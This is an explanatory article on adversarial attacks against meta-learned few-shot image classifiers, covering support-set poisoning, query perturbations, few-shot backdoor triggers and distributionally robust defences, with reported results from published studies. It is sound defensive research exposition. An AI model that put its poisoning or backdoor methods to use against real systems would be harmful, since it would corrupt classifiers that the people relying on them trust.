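# Adversarial attacks on meta-learned initialisations and distributionally robust defences

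## Meta-learned initialisations, adversarial attacks and worst-case training objectives

In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few labelled examples. The best-known version produces a *meta-learned initialisation*, a set of model parameters that a few gradient steps (small corrections that reduce the model's error) can turn into a good model for the new task. This approach suits settings where data are scarce or new categories keep arriving. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) names face recognition from a few images as one application.

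Reliance on so few examples makes the model vulnerable to attack. Someone who can alter those examples, the inputs the model classifies afterwards, or the data used to learn the initialisation may be able to make the model fail while everything looks normal to a human observer. Many proposed defences train the model to minimise the worst-case loss over some chosen set instead of the average loss. The general theory of such objectives is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO).

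### Learning a task from 25 images

Most experiments in this field use small image-classification problems. For example, a 5-way 5-shot task might involve five kinds of animal that never appeared in training, with five labelled photographs of each. The model adapts on these 25 images, called the *support set*, and is then tested on other photographs of the same five animals, called the *query set*. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) used 15 query images per class at test time, or 75 per task. Random guessing gets 20% of them right on average. An attack can push accuracy well below that because it steers the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

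Image collections do not come divided into such tasks, so researchers construct them by sampling. A common source is miniImageNet, a collection of 60,000 colour images in 100 classes. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) follows a widely used split of 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for the final test. To build a training task, a program picks five of the 64 classes at random, then some images of each for the support set and different images of each for the query set. The test tasks come from the 20 held-out classes, and researchers report the average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of tasks. This average can hide a good deal of variation between tasks.

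Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method for learning an initialisation, known as MAML. Write θ for the initialisation, Sᵢ and Qᵢ for the support and query sets of task i, and L(θ, S) for the average loss of a model with parameters θ on the examples in S. In the *inner loop* the model adapts to one task. With a single gradient step of size α, the adapted parameters are

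φᵢ = θ − α∇L(θ, Sᵢ).

The *outer loop* then improves the initialisation across n tasks by solving

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(φᵢ, Qᵢ).

This objective evaluates the loss at the adapted parameters φᵢ but minimises it over the starting point θ, so the outer gradient must include the effect of θ on the result of the inner step. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is (I − α∇²L(θ, Sᵢ)) ∇L(φᵢ, Qᵢ), where I is the identity matrix and ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. Second derivatives add substantial computation to MAML, and a first-order variant reduces it by leaving them out.

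A toy problem from Finn and colleagues shows how this differs from ordinary pre-training. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the model must reconstruct the wave from ten points. Training one network on all the waves at once gives it contradictory targets, because the same input has a different correct output in each task. MAML trains θ so that one gradient step, computed on the ten points, brings the model close to the right wave, even if θ itself fits none of the waves.

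Finn and colleagues also describe their procedure as maximising the sensitivity of new tasks' losses to the parameters, so that small parameter changes bring large improvements. Each support image supplies one twenty-fifth of the inner gradient in a 5-way 5-shot task and one fifth in a 5-way 1-shot task, whereas a single image has little influence in conventional training on 50,000 images. It seems plausible that an initialisation that responds strongly to good examples also responds strongly to bad ones, which would be a security weakness, but experiments would be needed to measure the resulting damage.

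Other meta-learners adapt less of the network. R2-D2, introduced by Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, fits only the last layer to the support set during each task, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). MetaOptNet, by Lee and colleagues, also refits only the last layer, but with a linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between classes. ProtoNet, by Snell and colleagues, averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average, without any fitting.

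Strictly speaking, these three methods learn a feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers), not an initialisation. But they share the support set, the query set and the two loops with MAML, and Goldblum and colleagues study them alongside it.

### Small changes that cause errors

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ to an input, chosen to make the model err. The usual limit is that no pixel value changes by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common choice for colour images is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour channel of each pixel change by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that digital images use, about 3% of the range.

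Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such faint changes to the number of pixels. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εnm. A miniImageNet picture of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours holds 21,168 values, so at ε = 8/255 the invisible shifts raise the sum by about 664m.

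Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker puts the gradient of the loss with respect to the input in the place of the weights. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which for an image x with true label y computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

FGSM takes one full-sized step and trusts the gradient at the starting point. Where the loss curves, that trust is misplaced, and several smaller steps do better. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats

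xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where η is a small step size and Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative loss.) Goldblum and colleagues, for instance, test with 20 steps of size 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255. Against an adapted few-shot model, the attacker computes these gradients at φ, the parameters after adaptation.

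Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find perturbations much more damaging to the model than those found by projected gradient descent (PGD). They base this on running PGD from many random starting points near the same image, but acknowledge that isolated, more damaging perturbations may exist. PGD has nevertheless become the customary test.

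Researchers often report both *clean accuracy*, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a weak attack misses perturbations that a strong one would find. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. We learn little from comparing two defences if one was tested against FGSM and the other against 20 steps of PGD.

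### Where an attacker can intervene

A few-shot classifier makes a prediction in three stages. The meta-training data determine θ, θ and the support set determine φ, and φ and a query input determine the prediction. An attacker can interfere at each stage, and how widely the effects spread depends on the stage.

The *query attack* comes last in this chain. After the model has adapted on clean examples, the attacker perturbs an input it must classify. This is a standard adversarial example applied to a few-shot model. The attacker has to perturb each input they want the model to misclassify.

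In a *support attack* the attacker perturbs the support set before the model adapts, so that the adapted model errs on clean inputs. Security researchers call any such tampering with learning data poisoning. One intervention can now spoil all later predictions in the task, including those on inputs that the attacker never touches. The computation is harder. The attacker looks for an altered support set S′, close to S, that maximises

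L(θ − α∇L(θ, S′), Q),

and so has to differentiate through the inner step much as the outer loop of MAML does. The real query images usually lie in the future, which means that the attacker needs other examples of the same classes to stand in for Q. Success shows up in a different place too: the relevant figure is accuracy on unaltered query images after adaptation to altered support images.

An attack on the meta-training data happens earliest and has the widest effect, because it changes the initialisation θ itself and so harms every task later learned from it. However, the attacker does not know which tasks those will be, and the attack's effect must survive both the rest of meta-training and adaptation on clean examples.

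Protecting one stage does not guarantee protection at the others. Adapting on a poisoned support set can remove the robustness of an initialisation that yields robust models from clean support sets, and inspecting the support set does not protect against perturbed queries.

### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training minimises the expected loss under one probability distribution, which the training data stand in for. If the cases that arise in use follow another distribution, low training loss promises little. *Robust optimisation*, an older alternative, drops probabilities altogether and prepares for the single worst case in a set, which often makes for very cautious decisions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present DRO as a blend of the two and trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf, who had to choose how much stock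 to order when he knew only the mean and variance of demand. The general objective is

min over θ of max over P in 𝒰 of E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)],

where Z is a random case, ℓ(θ, Z) is the loss on it, and E_P is the average when Z follows the distribution P. The set 𝒰 is the *uncertainty set* (Kuhn and colleagues call it the ambiguity set). One can read the formula as a game in which the designer picks θ first and an opponent then picks the most harmful distribution that 𝒰 allows.

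The objective depends on 𝒰, the set of distributions the opponent can choose from. If 𝒰 contains only one distribution, the objective is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution over the possible cases, the opponent puts all probability on the worst case and the objective is robust optimisation. According to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), sets that are too broad can produce overly pessimistic models optimised for implausible distributions.

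Uncertainty sets also differ in what they let the opponent change. Some let it change only the weight of each observed case, while others let it alter the cases themselves, as an attacker does by editing pixels. In meta-learning, one must also decide whether a case is an example within a task, a whole task, or a client in federated learning.

**Examples within a task.** Here Z is an image with its label. Adversarial training, the standard defence against perturbed inputs, turns out to belong in this group. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues it solves

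min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. It maximises the loss for each image separately and then averages, whereas DRO maximises the average loss over a set of distributions. The two are linked by the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. With exponent p = ∞, it is the longest distance that any of the mass travels, when the mass is moved so as to make that distance as small as possible.

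Now let 𝒰 contain all distributions within p = ∞ Wasserstein distance ε of the data, with labels fixed. The opponent can then move every image by at most ε, and it does the most harm by moving each one to the point within ε that maximises the loss. This is the same computation as the inner maximum of adversarial training. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the equality as a lemma, and Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also treat the pointwise attack as the case p = ∞.

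With p = 2, the limit applies to the root mean square of the movements, so the opponent can move some images further than others. For example, it could move a quarter of the images by 2ε and leave the rest unchanged. It doesn't need to move images that the model already gets wrong, which lets it move the others further. The maximum now couples all the images, and training methods typically use a dual form that replaces the hard limit with a penalty on movement.

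A worst-case objective for a few-shot model must also specify which images the adversary can perturb. If the adversary perturbs query images after adaptation, the objective addresses query attacks. To address support attacks, the maximisation must include the support examples used in the inner step. The two objectives protect against different attacks, even if they use the same formula for 𝒰.

**Tasks.** Here Z is a whole task and its loss is L(φᵢ, Qᵢ), the query loss after adaptation. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main training objectives. Standard meta-learning minimises the average loss over tasks, and worst-case meta-learning minimises the loss on the hardest task. An intermediate option minimises the *tail risk* (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR), which is the average loss over a given fraction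 of tasks, those with the highest losses.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. Suppose one initialisation gives losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0 on four tasks, and another gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The first has the lower average loss, 0.75 against 0.9. The second has the lower loss on its worst task, 1.1 against 2.0, and the lower average loss on its worst two tasks, 1.0 against 1.25. Which initialisation is better depends on whether a failure on one task is tolerable.

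These objectives fit the DRO formula because the opponent reweights the tasks. If it can choose any weights, it puts all the weight on the task with the highest loss, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* uses this argument for groups of examples within an ordinary dataset. A low loss on the worst training group need not mean a low loss on the worst group at test time, a caution from the same paper that also applies to tasks. Reweighting protects against an unfavourable mix of tasks, such as a deployment where hard tasks are common. It does not change any pixels, so there is no reason to expect it to make the model resistant to PGD.

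The last level involves *federated learning*, which trains one model on data that stay with their owners. A server sends the current parameters to the *clients*, which may be phones, sensors or organisations such as hospitals. Each client updates the parameters on its own data for a few steps and returns only the result, which the server averages with the others and sends out for the next round. *Real-Time Edge Intelligence in the Making* (Lin, Yang and Zhang, 2020) applies this method to meta-learning by treating each client as a task. Each client splits its data into a support part and a query part and runs both loops locally. Together they produce an initialisation that a new client can adapt with a few examples of its own. The server cannot inspect the raw data because they never leave the clients, which gives a dishonest client a way to interfere with meta-training.

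Lin and colleagues weight each client by the size of its dataset. If one client holds 900 examples and another 100, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and an increase of 0.5 in the smaller client's loss adds only 0.05 to the overall objective. A DRO objective over clients lets the opponent choose the weights, so training focuses on whichever client the model currently performs worst on. This protects an honest client with unusual or scarce data, but it assumes that clients report truthfully. A client that sends false updates is a different problem, which putting extra weight on the worst-off client could even make worse.

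## Perturbing the few examples a model adapts on

### The leverage of one example

Suppose a model adapts with a single gradient step on K labelled examples. If ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) denotes the loss on example i, the adapted parameters are

φ = θ − (α/K) Σᵢ ∇θℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

An attacker who adds a small change δ to one input, xⱼ, affects only one term of the sum. To first order, the adapted parameters move by

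Δφ ≈ −(α/K) [∇ₓ∇θℓ(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ)] δ.

The bracket contains the mixed derivative of the loss, a matrix of how the example's loss gradient for each parameter changes with each of its pixels. The loss on the query set then changes by about ∇L(φ, Q)ᵀΔφ. If the attacker may shift each pixel by at most ε, the best first-order choice is to shift every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient in that product. This is FGSM with the gradient computed through the adaptation step.

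Few-shot learning is vulnerable to this attack because of the factor 1/K, but the mixed derivative matters just as much, and it depends on θ. Meta-training could lead to an initialisation where this derivative is large or small, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether MAML makes a network more vulnerable than another way of preparing it would.

Suppose a model with one parameter predicts θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², initial θ = 0 and step size α = 1, and the true slope is 2. The support set is the single point (1, 2). The gradient is (θx − y)x = −2, so one step takes the model from 0 to the correct slope of 2. If an attacker moves the input from 1 to 1.1 without changing the label, the gradient becomes −2.2 and the model ends up with a slope of 2.2. If the support set instead holds ten copies of (1, 2) and the attacker moves the input of one copy to 1.1, the average gradient is −2.02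 and the slope is 2.02.

The error in the slope is ten times smaller with ten points than with one. The loss on a clean query point (1, 2) is a hundred times smaller, 0.0002 instead of 0.02, because the clean model was exactly right and the loss grows with the square of the error. Real few-shot classifiers are far from exactly right, so the first-order term in the change in loss usually matters too.

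If the attacker moves all ten points to 1.1, the slope is 2.2 again. Extra examples help only while the attacker's share of them shrinks. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues observed the same pattern in a different kind of few-shot learner. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict a new input's label from a list of labelled examples, with no further change to the network's parameters. Longer lists made the models more robust when a fixed number of examples were altered, but made almost no difference when a fixed proportion were altered.

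Anwar and colleagues also proved that when nothing limits the size of the change, an attacker who replaces a single example can make a simple one-layer transformer trained on linear regression output any prediction. The transformer computes essentially what one gradient step would give, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the attacker can choose a label that produces the desired sum. With more examples, the attacker only needs a more extreme label. The limit on pixel changes therefore matters a great deal for image attacks. Some work on certified defences drops that limit. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), for example, lets the attacker rewrite a fixed number of support examples, including their labels.

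With more than one adaptation step, the same alteration can cause an error in the opposite direction. In the toy example with one support point at 1.1, a second step lowers the slope from 2.2 to 1.74, and with further steps it converges to 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82, the slope that fits the altered point perfectly. An attacker who planned for one step and wanted too high a slope would get one that was too low if the model took more steps.

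Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive a formula of the same form as the one above for a model trained until its loss reaches a minimum. Their formula replaces the step size α with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and all derivatives are taken at the trained parameters. In the toy example it predicts a slope of 1.8. Dividing by the number of examples is therefore common to all learning from data, and in few-shot learning that number is very small.

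### Changing one image in twenty-five

In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) used this leverage to build MetaAttacker, an attack on MAML. Their attacker knows the initialisation and the adaptation procedure, and can see the whole support set. The attacker can change at most k support images, and each pixel in them by at most ε, while the labels stay correct.

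MetaAttacker uses the original support images as a substitute for the future query images. It looks for an altered support set S′ that maximises

L(φ′, S), where φ′ is the result of adapting θ on S′.

The attack searches for alterations to the training images that make a model trained on the altered images misclassify the originals. If S contains five typical photographs of each animal, a model that fails on them will probably fail on other photographs of the same animals.

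For a given choice of images, the attack runs 100 steps of PGD on their pixels. At each step, it adapts the model on the current altered set, computes the loss on the clean set, and backpropagates through every adaptation step to the pixels, which requires second derivatives. Xu and colleagues note that simpler first-order attacks lose most of their effectiveness once MAML takes several adaptation steps. The reversal in the toy example may be one reason.

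The attacker also has to decide which images to alter. There are about 3.3 million ways to pick ten images out of 25, so Xu and colleagues choose greedily. They try altering each image on its own, keep the one that raises the loss most, then try adding each of the remaining 24, and so on. Choosing ten images this way takes 205 runs of the attack. The result may not be the worst possible set of ten, so the reported accuracies could overstate the model's accuracy against a more thorough search.

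They tested a network with four convolutional layers on 100 five-way, five-shot tasks from miniImageNet, with ε = 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean query images for three different numbers of adaptation steps.

| Support images | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 of 25 altered | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 of 25 altered | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
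| 5 of 25 altered | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 of 25 altered | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| 10 of 25 with random noise | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| All clean, random initialisation | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 |

With one adaptation step, altering a single image lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. Altering ten images lowers it to 16.2%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This also cancels the entire gain from meta-training, since the same network reaches 23.4% when it starts from random parameters and adapts on clean images.

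Random noise within the same pixel limit has almost no effect, even when added to ten images. This fits the earlier arithmetic about many small shifts. If all pixel values had equally strong effects, shifts with random signs would mostly cancel and their total effect would grow with the square root of the number of values, while shifts with well-chosen signs would add up in full. A miniImageNet image has 21,168 values, so well-chosen signs would produce about 145 times the total effect of random ones.

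Xu and colleagues attacked only miniImageNet tasks on which the adapted model had scored above 55%, because they saw no point in attacking a model that had already failed. Some tasks ended below 40% without any attack. Clean accuracy with one step was 58.8% over all tasks, so the filter raised the starting accuracy by 4.5 points. The average fall over unfiltered tasks would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because a task that starts at 35% can lose only 15 points before it reaches chance.

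The model was much more robust on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. With one adaptation step, altering one image lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 96.2%, even though the pixel limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times as large as 8/255. Altering two images lowered accuracy to 93.3%, five to 77.8% and ten to 61.4%, which is still well above the 46.6% of a random initialisation. The model was probably more robust here because the characters are easy to tell apart, so the adapted parameters must move a long way before it misclassifies a clean query.

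### Reaching one class through another

An attacker who wants a camera to miss one kind of object has no reason to ruin the rest of the classifier, and a general collapse would attract attention. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of targeted attack by measuring how many query images of one target class the adapted model still recognised. In one version the attacker altered support images of the target class, and in the other the attacker could alter only those of a different class.

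Altering all five support images of the target class left MAML recognising only around 10% of that class's query images. Altering support images of other classes also worked. For example, changes to pictures of dogs made the model worse at recognising cats. This indirect attack worked best when MAML took one adaptation step. With five or ten steps, the direct attack was clearly stronger in most cases.

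This happens because the dog and cat images contribute to one gradient when MAML adapts, and that gradient updates parameters that all the classes share. Checking only the support images of the class one cares about is therefore not enough.

With ProtoNet, by contrast, direct changes badly damaged recognition of the target class, but changes to another class had hardly any effect. Because ProtoNet averages each class separately, altered dog images can move only the dog average. A cat would be misclassified only if that average moved close enough to the cat's features to become the nearest one. Xu and colleagues also attacked SNAIL, a network that reads the labelled examples as a sequence followed by the query, and both the direct and the indirect attack succeeded easily. They reported these comparisons on Omniglot and wrote that miniImageNet gave similar results.

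ProtoNet's isolation is a disadvantage in the direct case, because one altered image makes up a fifth of its class average but only one twenty-fifth of the gradient in MAML.

### Why more adaptation steps help a little

Xu and colleagues say a meta-learned model is more vulnerable to poisoning because it is tuned on few samples and for few steps.

Their miniImageNet results partly support this. Altering one image lowers accuracy by 15.1 points after one step and 9.9 after ten. (Their text gives the clean ten-step accuracy as 65.2%, but their table gives 66.5%. With the lower figure, the ten-step loss is 8.6 points.) With five altered images, the loss falls from 37.7 points after one step to 25.9 after ten. But the slowest adapter is both the most accurate on clean data and the least damaged. All of these models also start from a MAML initialisation and differ in the number of steps, so the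 comparison does not directly test whether an initialisation built for quick learning is more fragile than one that was not.

Taking more adaptation steps helps little when ten images are altered, as the accuracy loss is 47.1 points after one step and 43.7 after ten. On Omniglot, the benefit stops at five steps. With five altered images, accuracy is 77.8% after one step, 82.2% after five and 80.9% after ten.

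Theory offers one possible reason for the pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, studied a learner that takes several gradient steps on its examples, where the step size is the best one for clean data. The more steps it takes, the smaller each step should be. They then gave the learner misleading examples, namely correctly labelled points that lie right beside the query but on the other side of the class boundary. The upper bound they proved on its error has the form

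c₁ − c₂(1 − c/L)ᴸ,

where L is the number of steps, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and c grows with the number of misleading examples. A larger power means a lower bound on the error. For c = 0.5 the power is 0.50 with one step, 0.59 with five and 0.60 with ten, so nearly all the benefit arrives in the first few steps.

The figures for one altered image follow a similar pattern (48.2%, 55.6% and 56.6%), but with two altered images most of the improvement comes between five and ten steps. The explanation also applies to MAML only if the ten-step model takes smaller steps, and practitioners may not set it up that way. Anwar and colleagues let attackers change examples arbitrarily and found that deeper transformers were not consistently more robust, although one common account of such networks treats each extra layer as an extra step of gradient descent.

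Some of the apparent robustness may come from a weaker attack. With ten adaptation steps, the attacker must optimise through a longer and more nonlinear computation than with one, yet MetaAttacker used 100 PGD steps in both cases. Running the attack for longer, or from several starting points, would help to distinguish real robustness from a weak attack.

The question may be less pressing in practice, because Ye and Chao find in *How to Train Your MAML to Excel in Few-Shot Classification* that MAML needs a large number of inner-loop steps to do well, contrary to common practice. The most alarming figures from Xu and colleagues come from the one-step setting, which a careful user therefore has the least reason to choose.

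### Attackers who do not know the model

MetaAttacker needs the model's parameters. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) asked what happens when the attacker lacks them. Their method, adversarial support poisoning, resembles MetaAttacker in computing the altered images together and following the gradient through the adaptation procedure, so that the images can reinforce each other. Unlike MetaAttacker, it assumes the attacker has extra labelled images of the same classes. The attack maximises the loss on these images, called the *seed* query set, and is tested on query images not used in the optimisation.

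Most of the experiments use Simple CNAPs, a few-shot learner that adapts without inner-loop gradient steps. A second network takes the support set as input and outputs numbers that scale and shift the features inside an image network. A classifier similar to ProtoNet then compares each query with the class averages. Oldewage and colleagues report similar outcomes for MAML and ProtoNet. The tasks come from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines several image collections and whose support sets can contain up to 500 images.

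For comparison they used the *swap* attack, which takes less computation. The attacker first lets the model adapt on clean images, then computes ordinary adversarial query images against it, and finally puts those images into the support set with their correct labels. Each image is made to fool the already adapted model, regardless of its effect as training data, so the computation does not have to pass through the adaptation procedure.

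When the attacker knew the model, the joint attack was far stronger than the swap attack. It altered 20% of the images in each class, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range (about 13 of 255 steps). On ImageNet tasks, the joint attack cut accuracy from 52.2% to 14.8%, while the swap attack cut it to 42.8%. On aircraft photographs, the joint attack cut accuracy from 78.5% to 7.2%, and the swap attack cut it to 65.3%. Accuracy under the joint attack was even lower on the seed images (1.5% on ImageNet), so part of the attack's effect was specific to the images used to compute it.

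Simple drawings were again more resistant. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits and from 74.1% to 41.3% on quick sketches, the two smallest relative losses among the ten collections.

The advantage vanished when the attacker computed the images on one model and used them against another. Oldewage and colleagues kept the learning method and changed only the feature extractor. The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, when the attacker altered half of the support set.

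| Model under attack | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used to compute the attack | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Same extractor, without the scaling and shifting | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Separately trained extractor | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

Most of the damage disappeared on the second extractor, even though it had the same architecture as the first and had trained on the same data under similar conditions. The joint attack did no better there than the swap attack. In another test, on ImageNet tasks with a tighter pixel limit, the joint attack cut accuracy on the known model from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap attack cut it only to 50.9%. The joint attack was weaker than the swap attack against the separately trained extractor, where clean accuracy was 45.7%. It lowered accuracy to 41.8%, and the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%.

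Oldewage and colleagues describe the pixel changes in the CIFAR-100 test as mostly imperceptible, but by their own conversion the limit was 30% of the pixel range, almost ten times the 8/255 that Xu and colleagues allowed. Half the support set was also altered. These conditions favour the attacker, yet the unknown model kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy.

They suspected that the attack transferred poorly because the two models' class boundaries differ and because the attack fits one model too closely, so they tried several remedies.

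For the first, the attacker showed images to the target model and used its predictions as labels when computing the attack. This helped, bringing the target down to 19.2%, but it helped the swap attack almost as much (21.4%). It also requires access to the target's predictions.

Oldewage and colleagues tried three remedies for the second problem. Starting the joint attack from ordinary adversarial images did not help. When they varied the clean images that accompanied the altered ones, the joint attack matched the swap attack in one setting and did worse in another. Randomly switching off some of the scaling and shifting during the computation helped slightly. They judge the resulting differences from the swap attack statistically insignificant, although for one variant the 95% intervals they report (26.5 ± 1.8 and 30.5 ± 1.5) do not overlap.

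Attacks on other few-shot learners can also transfer poorly. Anwar and colleagues computed attacks on one transformer and tried them on another with the same architecture and training recipe but a different random seed. The attacks transferred well between small models and badly between large ones. The researchers suggest that large networks with equal accuracy may learn from their examples in different ways. If so, there is no particular reason to expect an attack tailored to one way of learning to work against another. However, their attacks targeted a specific wrong prediction, which is harder to transfer than a general loss of accuracy.

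Oldewage and colleagues conclude that poor transfer keeps their attack from being a practical threat, since attackers rarely know the inner workings of the target. This conclusion depends on how people build few-shot systems, and many start from a published network and adapt it on their own images. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, assume that the victim and the attacker download the same trusted pretrained model, and that the victim, short of data, collects some support images from an untrustworthy source. The attacker then knows the model, so the strong results apply.

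MetaAttacker uses the full support set as well as knowledge of the model, and it picks the most damaging images in the set. A person who contributes one photograph to a collection usually cannot see the other 24 or choose which of the 25 to supply. The 15-point loss from one image therefore applies to an attacker with much more control than such a contributor has.

An earlier workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021), covered several few-shot algorithms and proposed a form of adversarial training that improved robustness to altered support and query images.

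### Is the meta-learned initialisation to blame?

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Oldewage and colleagues compared a meta-learned initialisation with an ordinarily pretrained network under the same attack, so the small support set alone could explain the damage. The first study's random initialisation shows how well an unprepared network does on clean data, but it is not a substitute for the pretrained network because an attack can barely lower accuracy that starts near chance. The useful comparison would train one architecture with MAML and again by ordinary classification, adapt both networks on the same 25 images with the same steps, and attack both with the same method.

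Support attacks can also succeed after ordinary pretraining. Koh and Liang took a standard pretrained image network, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted that layer to 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591 separately, they looked for an invisible change to a single training image that would flip the prediction, and they succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering two training images flipped 77% of the predictions, and altering ten flipped all but one.

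This is striking for a support set of 1,800, but the goal was much narrower than in MetaAttacker. Flipping the prediction for one chosen test image needs only a small shift of the decision boundary near that image, whereas lowering overall accuracy needs errors across the whole query set. Koh and Liang did find that one altered training image could affect many test images, at least when they were similar, and in one case it flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs of the same dog.

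They also took measurements to explain why such faint changes had any effect. The altered image moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixels, but by about that typical distance in the features that the last layer receives. The pretrained network magnified the change without any meta-learning. In the leverage formula, the mixed derivative was large enough to make up for a very small 1/K.

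Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, in a study of *backdoors*. A backdoored classifier behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then outputs a class of the attacker's choice. Their trigger is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which the attacker first designs to push an image's features far from their normal position. The attacker then alters the support images by at most 8/255, so that the features of the target class move towards those of patched images and the features of the other classes move away. The labels remain correct and the patch never appears in the support set. After adaptation, the model associates the patch with the target class.

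Liu and colleagues altered all 25 support images and measured how often the model gave a patched query the target label. The rate was 81.2% for MAML, 60.1% for ProtoNet and 89.1% for Baseline++, which pretrains a network by ordinary classification and then fits a new last layer to the support set. Accuracy on clean queries fell by 1.6 points for MAML and 5.9 for Baseline++, so Baseline++ did somewhat worse than MAML on both measures.

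That result needs some caution, because Liu and colleagues developed their method with Baseline++ as the main example. Their figures for seven older backdoor methods provide a check. Six of those methods use a visible trigger or a wrong label, which a person looking through 25 images would have a fair chance of spotting, but the figures still show how readily each model learns a false association. Across all eight methods, the success rate was higher on MAML in four cases and on Baseline++ in the other four. The gaps could be large in either direction. One method reached 77.1% on MAML and 34.8% on Baseline++, while another reached 50.4% on MAML and 69.8% on Baseline++.

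In the same study, the study's own attack had a success rate of 77.1% on Baseline++ with one support image per class. The rate rose with more images per class and levelled off beyond 15. This does not contradict the 1/K rule, because the attacker altered every image. A larger support set therefore gave no protection, and it gave the model more examples from which to learn the backdoor.

These backdoor figures make it harder to argue that MAML's initialisation is the main problem. The more important weakness seems to be reliance on a small support set of doubtful origin, which is also a weakness of models prepared by ordinary pretraining. The figures do not establish how well MetaAttacker would work against a pretrained network, because a backdoor attack has a different goal from reducing general accuracy and needs access to the query as well as the support set.

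## Ordinary support images that make adaptation fail

A small support set can make adaptation fail even if nobody tampers with it. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) changed only which real photographs a model adapted on, without altering pixels or labels. They found that this choice could determine whether the model classified most of the query images correctly or almost none.

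### Searching for the worst photographs

For each class in a task, Agarwal and colleagues set aside 400 images as candidates for the support set and 200 as query images. A 5-way 1-shot task then has 400⁵ possible support sets, about ten trillion, so they used a greedy search. They started with one random candidate per class. For the first class, they tried all 400 candidates, adapting the model afresh each time, and kept the image that gave the lowest accuracy on the 1,000 query images. They then did the same for each remaining class in turn, with the images already chosen held fixed. They made three passes through the classes because accuracy hardly fell after that. To look for the best support set, they ran the same search but kept the images that gave the highest accuracy.

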